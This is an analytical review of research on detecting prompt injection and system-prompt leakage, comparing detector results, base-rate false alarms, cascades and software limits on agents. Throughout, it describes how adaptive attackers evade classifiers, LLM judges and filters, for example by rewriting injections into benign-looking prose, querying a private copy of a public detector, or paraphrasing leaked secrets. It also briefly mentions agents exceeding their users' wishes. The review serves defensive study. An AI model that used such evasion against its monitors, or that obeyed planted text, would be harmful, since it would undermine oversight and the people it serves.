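Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the 12. Four of the defences were detectors that screen text: Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Two others, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on information that the attacker is assumed not to have. The remaining six change the prompt or train the model to resist attacks.

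The researchers tested the four screening detectors and MELON on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. A language model wrote injections and revised them using feedback from earlier attempts. For the screening detectors, this feedback included the verdict and confidence score. The automated attacker could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

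| Detector | Success, static attack | Success, adaptive attack | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The adaptive figures count scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once, so they do not mean that 90 per cent of malicious texts got past a detector. The detectors did make the attacker work harder. The median successful search took 46 queries with PIGuard and 13 without a detector, though 46 is still not many for an automated attacker.

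The static results gave little warning. PIGuard and MELON both stopped every static attack, yet the adaptive attacker defeated them in most scenarios.

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only 39 per cent of users' tasks, compared with 74 per cent without a detector. This fits Liu's finding that PIGuard raises many false alarms on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether it would still resist attacks at a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate. Prompt Guard barely affected users' tasks but stopped few attacks.

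The choice of model also mattered. With GPT-5 Mini, the attacker succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios both without a detector and with Prompt Guard. PIGuard lowered the figure to 49 per cent and Model Armor to 56 per cent. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would also give high success rates against GPT-5 Mini, but did not test this.

Many of the successful injections, like the camouflaged business notes that Pai studied, did not look harmful or contain an obvious attempt to override the user's request. Lowering a detector's threshold could catch more of them, but it would also flag more ordinary text. The attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

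### Defences that depend on a secret

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs, because the action then probably came from an instruction in the retrieved content. On Llama 3.3 70B, the automated attacker succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios without knowing about MELON, and in 95 per cent when Nasr and colleagues gave it full knowledge of the method and the code. A developer should therefore assume that the attacker knows how a published method works.

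DataSentinel was tested against a different automated attacker, trained through repeated attempts. The application was supposed to perform one classification task, and the attacker had to make it perform another without triggering an alarm. The attacker evaded DataSentinel in every case, and the application performed the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as without a defence. Known-answer detection in general has this weakness, because an injection can control the application without disrupting the detector's secret task.

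### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants whether a defence was in place.

The human and automated attackers had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in each, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the humans, because many people could try each scenario but the automated search ran only once. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the automated attacker.

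Most individual submissions failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8 per cent succeeded with Prompt Guard 2. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much they had practised. The share of successful submissions is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector protects.

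Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence, because detectors are fairly easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

### An earlier contest with several kinds of detector

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports the results of a public contest in which participants tried to plant malicious instructions in emails and could revise their attempts. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) lists five defences: Prompt Shields (a trained classifier), TaskTracker (an activation probe), Spotlighting (a method of marking untrusted text), an LLM judge, and a combination of all four.

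Each defence protected two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, both now old. Every combination of scenario, model and defence was a separate level. The contest had 621 registered participants and a $10,000 prize pool. Teams earned extra points for solving levels early and for solving those that few others had, which gave them a reason to keep working on the hardest defences.

This design allows a fairer comparison than results from separate papers, because teams faced a classifier, a probe and a judge in the same scenarios. But none of the listed defences was a rule-based filter on its own.

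Attacks from such a contest become static when reused to test another detector. Munirathinam's rules caught nearly all the LLMail-Inject emails in one test, but the participants had written those emails to defeat other defences. Participants facing those rules would have had good reason to avoid explicit override orders.

### Injections found on real websites

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of web pages and used part of it to test much newer models. Each pair contains a page with an injection and a clean copy of that page. Of these injections, 32,187 came from live websites that a browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy but left the injections unchanged.

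Each page comes in four views because different browser agents read pages in different forms. The views are the page's HTML code, a simplified text version in Markdown, the accessibility tree (a structured outline of the page's elements), and a screenshot.

The table shows results for two of these views on 9,175 test pairs. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on other pairs from the benchmark, while the other models acted as LLM judges. Recall is calculated from the F1, accuracy and false-positive rate that Chen and colleagues report.

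| Detector | Recall, HTML | False positives, HTML | Recall, Markdown | False positives, Markdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 97% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 97% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 77% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 16% | 6.5% |

Even recent frontier models had trouble combining high recall with few false alarms. GPT-6 Astra caught nearly every injection but flagged about one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer clean pages but missed at least a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard had the advantage of being trained on the same benchmark. On HTML, it caught more attacks and flagged fewer clean pages than either of them. But on Markdown, it missed more attacks than GPT-6 Astra and flagged more clean pages than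 Claude Opus 5.5.

The view also affected which attacks the detectors caught. Recall was about 4 percentage points lower on Markdown for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, but 14 to 16 points lower for three subtler classes, such as attempts to override the user's preferences. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B caught 74 per cent of attacks in its best text view and 88 per cent when an alarm in any of the three text views counted as a detection. But checking every view takes longer and gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

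Screenshots were harder for most of the judges tested. The best of four prompted models had an F1 of 0.79 and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of clean pages, while a version of BrowseSafe-Guard that reads images had an F1 of 0.93 and wrongly flagged 6 per cent.

In 24.4 per cent of the pairs, the page and the injection share no language, usually because an English injection appears on a page in another language. Chen and colleagues do not report detection scores by language, so the results do not show whether the detectors work as well outside English.

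Recall on the open web is probably lower than these figures suggest, because the benchmark excludes any attack that its automated checks missed. The researchers first searched for injections with an LLM-based classifier and 25 regular expressions. They then asked three frontier models to judge each page twice, and kept it only if at least four of the six votes indicated an injection.

### Revising the real attacks

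Chen and colleagues replayed the injections unchanged against seven agents without a separate detector, and they succeeded in only 0.5 to 4 per cent of 1,024 tasks. The team then used an automated attacker, BrowseSafe-Adapt, which revises an injection in response to the agent's behaviour. With up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and between 79 and 95 per cent against the other five agents.

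Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer were easier than those that had to change something in an application. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the first kind succeeded 41 per cent of the time and the second 8 per cent. It may therefore be easier to make a furniture shop's assistant give biased advice than to make it issue a refund, though the shop's model may not resist attacks as well as Sonnet 5.

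Chen and colleagues repeated the test on an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard checking the Markdown version of each page before the agent read it. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead.

| Measure | No detector | BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack success, original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
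| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Success within 64 attempts, goals that change an application | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Mean attempts per task | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| User tasks completed with no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5 per cent of the pages with original injections, so a static test would have made it look highly effective. Against the adaptive attacker, it lowered the attacker's success rate after 64 attempts by only about nine percentage points. It was more useful against an attacker who gave up after eight attempts, and against attacks that had to change an application.

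Of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent, 848 used pages that the detector let through. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the user's task. The detector blocked 6.9 per cent of clean pages, which explains why users' tasks failed more often.

Chen and colleagues also compared how 15 models behaved as judges and as agents. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection as an agent, it flagged the same page as an attack when judging it separately. A separate judging step could therefore have caught many of these injections, although the judges also raised frequent false alarms. But the comparison used the original injections, which nobody had revised to fool a judge.

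### A persistent attempt to extract the system prompt

Deep and colleagues tested leakage instead of injection. They put three invented credentials in a system prompt and tried to extract them from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's own safety filters turned off. The attacker, which also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw only the replies. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing and so has an interest in showing that defences need testing.

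One of the nine configurations checked the user's message with regular expressions and then with an LLM judge. It lasted 39 rounds, or at most 390 attempts, before the attacker obtained a near-complete leak. Every other single defence in the extended test lasted longer, including an instruction to keep the credentials secret, which lasted 49 rounds. The exact order may be partly luck, because the researchers report repeated runs only for configurations that included a filter on replies.

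That filter blocks any reply containing text copied from the system prompt. It had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, half of them against a configuration that combined it with the other defences. But the scoring also counted only copied text as a leak, such as a credential or seven or more consecutive words from the prompt, so a filter that blocks copied text will score almost perfectly. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss paraphrased and encoded leaks.

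The test shows that an exact-match filter can keep a credential from appearing unaltered in a reply, even if the attacker successfully manipulates the model. The filter gives much less protection to the shop's discount rule, which the assistant could explain in other words. In some campaigns, the attacker also learned about secrets from how refusals changed, even though no reply contained the secrets.

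Without the filter, the combined configuration leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the worst leak scored only 0.10. The remaining layers together therefore limited the damage far better than any of them did alone. Nasr and colleagues found that stacked detectors still failed, but they attacked agents through injected content and measured a different goal, so the two results do not directly conflict.

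### Tests by a detector's own developers

PIShield, AgentWatcher and AdvGuard all did well against adaptive attackers. In each case, however, the detector's developers designed or set up the attack.

Zou and colleagues gave their attacker full access to PIShield but only 100 search steps, whereas a widely used search method takes 500 steps to optimise a single short text, according to Nasr and colleagues. Wang and colleagues attacked AgentWatcher's monitor directly, using a language model to read the monitor's responses and rate how completely each injection had escaped detection. They still warn that robustness against strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult to achieve. Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard against attackers that saw the application's replies and refusals but did not try to avoid the patterns AdvGuard looks for.

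Developers' knowledge of their own detectors could help them find weaknesses, but they have less reason than outsiders to keep attacking once the results look good. Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates, but outside testing found higher rates. Similar figures for newer detectors therefore warrant caution until someone else has tried to defeat them.

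An adaptive attacker does not need to be sophisticated. Geng and colleagues tested eight defences, including PromptArmor, DataSentinel, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Attention Tracker. Their attacker got past many of these defences by rewriting injections with a 4-billion-parameter model, without access to the defences' internals. They also found defence especially difficult when the attacker's task is the same as the user's, because the injection may then contain only false information.

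An attacker with access to the underlying model can also evade an activation probe by searching for text that controls the model without triggering the probe. Qin and colleagues showed this in their small test of BASIS.

### Rules and models under the same pressure

A rule that searches user messages for fixed wording is the easiest detector to evade. The attacker needs only a phrase the rule does not cover, and may find one by accident. Some of Gakh and Bahsi's attacks got past Vigil's rules by using an unlisted verb, although no attacker had adapted to the rules.

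Trained classifiers tolerate more variation in wording, and evading them can weaken an attack. Biswas used an automated rewriter to make real injections read like harmless prose, and could only query the two detectors being tested. Almost all the rewritten texts got past both. But the softer wording made the target model less likely to obey, and only about one in six injections escaped detection and still worked.

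Evading a detector takes the attacker some extra work, but not much. Even a weak rewriter turned one injection in six into a working attack, and more capable attackers usually needed only tens of queries to defeat a classifier. If the classifier is public, the attacker can run those queries on a private copy, where the application's developer will not notice them.

An LLM judge can consider the user's task and the meaning of a text, so an attacker may have to change more than the wording to evade it. But the attacker can also use the text to manipulate the judge. Exact-match filters can't be manipulated this way, which is one reason they work well for secrets such as access keys.

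None of these tests fairly compares rules and models when the attacker adapts. In a fair test, the same attacker would get the same number of attempts against each detector, and the detectors would protect the same application and have similar false-positive rates. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a rule-based filter on its own against their adaptive attackers. Deep and colleagues ran regular expressions on user messages but tested them only in combination with an LLM judge, so their result does not show how long either would have lasted alone.

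## How should a detector's verdict be used?

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, even if its test scores are excellent. Blocking every flagged message therefore makes sense only if a missed attack would do far more harm than a false alarm. Otherwise, developers can choose a response that disrupts benign users less, and use ordinary software to limit what the model can do if an attack gets through.

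### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the furniture shop receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks and 99,900 are benign. LLM Guard had a recall of 99.9 per cent and a false-positive rate of 12.7 per cent in the leakage test by Gakh and Bahsi. At those rates:

attacks caught = 0.999 × 100 ≈ 100

false alarms = 0.127 × 99,900 ≈ 12,687

share of alarms that are real = 99.9 ÷ (99.9 + 12,687) ≈ 0.8 per cent

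The table repeats the calculation for the other tools in that test.

| Tool | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% | 100 | 12,687 | 0.8% |
| Rebuff | 98.1% | 3.4% | 98 | 3,397 | 2.8% |
| Gakh and Bahsi's combination | 98.1% | 1.6% | 98 | 1,598 | 5.8% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0–0.3% | 84 | 0–300 | 22–100% |

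Vigil's false alarms are given as a range because it was tested on only 1,000 benign prompts and flagged none of them. If its actual false-positive rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still about 5 per cent when p is 0.3 per cent. The shop could therefore get about 300 false alarms from Vigil.

Shire and Kim calculated the same effect for their best detector, which had an F1 above 0.98 on familiar data. Its precision would be 89 per cent if one message in ten were an attack, 43 per cent at one in 100 and 7 per cent at one in 1,000.

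For at least half the shop's alarms to be real, false alarms must not outnumber the attacks caught. With one attack per 1,000 messages, this requires a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent or less. To be reasonably confident that the rate is this low, the shop would need to run the detector on about 3,000 benign messages without a false alarm. Liu also treats recall at a low false-positive rate as the figure that matters when a detector screens every tool result.

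The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. As an illustration, *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) counts a false alarm as 1 unit of harm and a missed attack as 100. On that scale, the shop's 100 attacks would do 10,000 units of harm without a detector. If the shop blocked every message that LLM Guard flags, the total would be about 12,700, so it would be better off with no detector. The total would be about 3,600 with Rebuff and between 1,600 and 1,900 with Vigil. LLM Guard would be worth using only if a missed attack did more harm than about 127 wrongly blocked messages. Even this calculation favours the detectors, because it assumes that every missed attack succeeds.

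Checking fewer interactions can also improve precision, if attacks are more common among those checked. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Its precision is 8.3 per cent when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, but 47.6 per cent when one in 100 is. The paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common. The shop could run its strictest check only when the assistant is about to issue a refund.

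### Joining detectors

If an application raises an alarm when any of its detectors does, it catches more attacks but also flags more benign messages. Requiring all of them to agree lowers both recall and false alarms. For two detectors with recalls r₁ and r₂ and independent errors:

recall if either is enough = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

recall if both must agree = r₁ × r₂

False-positive rates combine in the same way. In the table, two invented detectors, each with 90 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false-positive rate, check the shop's 100,000 messages.

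| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| One detector alone | 90 | 1,998 |
| Either raises an alarm | 99 | 3,956 |
| Both raise an alarm | 81 | 40 |

Real detectors' errors often overlap. Each of these detectors misses ten attacks. If eight of those misses are shared, the "either" rule catches only 92 attacks. The shop would catch two more attacks than with one detector but get almost 2,000 more false alarms, assuming the false alarms remain independent.

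Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, planted text in legal contracts to influence an AI reviewer and tested eleven downloadable classifiers, including PIGuard and several versions of Prompt Guard. None could reliably detect passages that falsely claimed authority. These classifiers were not built to detect such claims, so adding more classifiers of the same kind would not help.

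Detectors with different designs are more likely to make different mistakes. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, removing two versions of the same model from a group of five left AUROC unchanged. An "any" rule, which flags an image if at least one detector does, also did badly because one detector's 396 false alarms all became false alarms for the group. LLM Guard and Vigil both use Protect AI's classifier, so running both mostly repeats the same check. Stacked detectors failed in Nasr and colleagues' tests, which suggests that even varied detectors may share weaknesses that an adaptive attacker can find.

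The "any" rule also makes false alarms build up in long documents that a detector reads in segments. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* gives the example of a 2,000-word document that its detector reads in 402 overlapping windows. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per window and independent errors, the detector would flag 98 per cent of clean documents of that length. To flag only 1 per cent of them, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0025 per cent per window.

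### Sending only some inputs to a judge

In a cascade, a fast detector checks every input and selects which ones a slower judge reads. If the judge reads only the flagged inputs, the final verdict is the same as under the "both" rule but takes much less processing time. Lan and colleagues measured about 44 milliseconds per input for Prompt Guard 2 and 3.9 seconds for GPT-5.5 as a judge. At those speeds, judging all 100,000 of the shop's messages would take 108 hours. Judging only the 12,787 that LLM Guard flags would take about 14 hours, plus roughly an hour for the classifier.

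An attack that the first detector misses never reaches the judge, so the first detector should have a low threshold. A false alarm only adds a call to the judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a cascade of this kind in the company's coding agent. A model first makes a quick decision on whether to block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the decision is to block, the same model reviews the action again with step-by-step reasoning.

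The second step reduced false positives on 10,000 real actions from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but it raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, which involved an agent exceeding its user's wishes rather than an injection. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, misses rose from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent.

Heimann and colleagues used a cascade in which Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each contract and Claude Opus 4.8 re-examined those it flagged. False positives fell from 1.67 per cent to zero on 683 contracts, while recall stayed at 90 per cent. The cascade cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus on every contract. Haiku had also wrongly flagged 80 per cent of contracts containing a harmless instruction to an AI reviewer, and Opus corrected all of those errors.

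A cascade can instead use the detector that is cheaper to run for the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to the judge. Lan and colleagues tested this on 47,611 texts. The share of missed attacks fell to 1 per cent only when more than 91.8 per cent of the texts went to the judge, and at that setting the system also flagged between 41 and 46 per cent of benign texts.

Both stages contributed to this failure. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average score of only 0.01, too low to mark them as uncertain. The researchers had also set the judge's threshold to avoid missing attacks, and the judge flagged 98.6 per cent of benign texts in the sample used to set it. Adjusting a classifier's scores to behave more like probabilities did not help, because the adjustment kept the texts in the same order. The test set was 88 per cent attacks, mostly from one benchmark, so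 these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Still, the results show that a cascade needs a first detector that scores attacks as at least uncertain and a judge that can clear benign texts.

### What an alarm costs a benign user

False alarms do the most harm when the detector's verdict is used to block messages. Shire and Kim point out that a blocked message never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get past a model's own refusal by rephrasing. If the detector flagged a customer's question about whether to ignore the care label on a cushion, the customer would get no answer. Akinrele and Gowda add that false alarms reduce users' trust in the safeguard and raise operating costs.

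An agent can often recover from a block if the application lets it continue. When Claude Code's check denies an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to finish the task. According to Anthropic, a false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user to step in. This also limits how many times a hijacked agent can try to get past the check.

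Removing the suspect text, as PromptArmor does, lets the assistant finish the task with the rest of the document. But if the alarm is false, the user gets an answer based on an incomplete text and may not realise it. In the shop, the missing sentence could be a warning about how to assemble a bench. Claude Code leaves suspicious tool results in place and adds a warning for the model. This has almost no downside for a benign user, but it protects the user only if the model follows the warning.

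Regenerating a reply with a dummy system prompt, as PromptKeeper does, makes the user wait longer and removes any details that depended on the real prompt.

Asking the user for approval interrupts them, and people get used to approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. In the company's study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of them. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

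The fall in rejections over a session is a good reason to ask people for approval rarely, even though Anthropic was arguing for its own product and the testers had less at stake because they were not working on their own code. If one of the shop's staff spent one minute on each of Rebuff's alarms, they would need 58 hours to check them all and would find 98 attacks.

Logging an alarm without acting on it doesn't affect the user at the time, but it doesn't stop attacks either, and the shop has to store the messages and protect customers' privacy. Logging is useful for measuring false alarms before the shop starts blocking, but staff who read the log the next morning are too late to stop a refund. In Poireault's report, Fogel argues that monitoring has to work at the same speed as the agents.

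### Should the system prompt be secret?

A missed leak does less damage if developers follow OWASP's advice that "the system prompt should not be considered a secret" and keep passwords and permission checks out of it. OWASP says software outside the model should enforce permissions in a predictable, auditable way, and recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access.

The furniture shop could follow this advice by moving the discount rule into its checkout software. The software would check whether a customer qualifies and notify the assistant only if they do. An attacker who extracted the system prompt would not find the rule, and an attacker who took control of the assistant could not grant the discount.

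The main counterargument is commercial, because a prompt that took months of testing is worth copying. *Module 7*, training material from the security company F5, compares leaking a system prompt to disclosing sensitive source code. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* calls system prompts a "secret sauce" that AI companies usually guard closely.

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of its Claude web and mobile apps. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the company also publishes past versions, but not the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork. According to its *System prompts* page, Anthropic shows one version for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. The published text also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, which Willison obtained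 just by asking Claude.

Anthropic's example shows that a successful product does not need a secret prompt. It is weaker evidence for a small company that rents its model, because the prompt may be most of what distinguishes its product. Such a company has a good commercial reason to keep its prompt private and detect leaks, but OWASP's advice against relying on a prompt's secrecy for security still applies to its passwords and permissions.

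### Limits outside the model

Software can also restrict an agent's actions without deciding whether a text is an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, a June 2026 review by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, relates these defences to older ideas in computer security. Under Biba's integrity model, from the 1970s, a program that reads untrusted data can no longer authorise sensitive actions. In the shop, an assistant that had read customer reviews could still answer questions, but the software would reject any refund it requested.

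The component that enforces such a rule is called a reference monitor. It must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Under a related principle, least privilege, each agent gets only the permissions it needs. An agent that summarises reviews, for example, does not need a refund tool.

Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. CaMeL plans each task from the user's request alone, then tracks the source of each piece of data and checks that source before a tool can use the data. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), agents protected by CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens.

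Narisetty and colleagues warn that the evidence for these systems comes almost entirely from static tests, which also made many detectors look strong before adaptive attackers defeated them. Partial exceptions include adaptive attacks that Progent's own developers ran.

The reviewers then tested Progent themselves, using a small Qwen model as the agent and 24 user tasks from AgentDojo. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. They also wrote an adaptive attack aimed at the language model that updates Progent's rules, disguising the malicious action as routine. It succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, but the disguise may have made the agent less likely to carry out the action, so the result could reflect a weak attack. The share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45 to 27 per cent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The reviewers work for LaunchSafe,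 which builds security tools of this kind.

A tool limit can also be too loose. *ToolFence* (2026) addresses attacks in which the agent uses a permitted tool with a value chosen by the attacker, such as the wrong account number. In Poireault's report, Fogel says that lists of approved commands have made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on them.

Fogel also discusses a broader rule from Meta, which builds on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Under Meta's rule, an agent may have at most two of these in a session without human approval. Fogel considers the rule a helpful way to limit damage but not a complete defence, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the three.

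Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. If a user asks it to read an email and add any meeting to a calendar, a rule that forbids all actions after reading the email would make the task impossible. Asking the user to approve each action brings back the problem of users approving out of habit. The software may also trust an attacker's text if a user pastes it in.

Neither limits on actions nor the critic in Google's browser protects against an attack that changes only what the assistant tells the user. The shop would still need a detector to catch a planted review that makes its assistant praise a bad bench.
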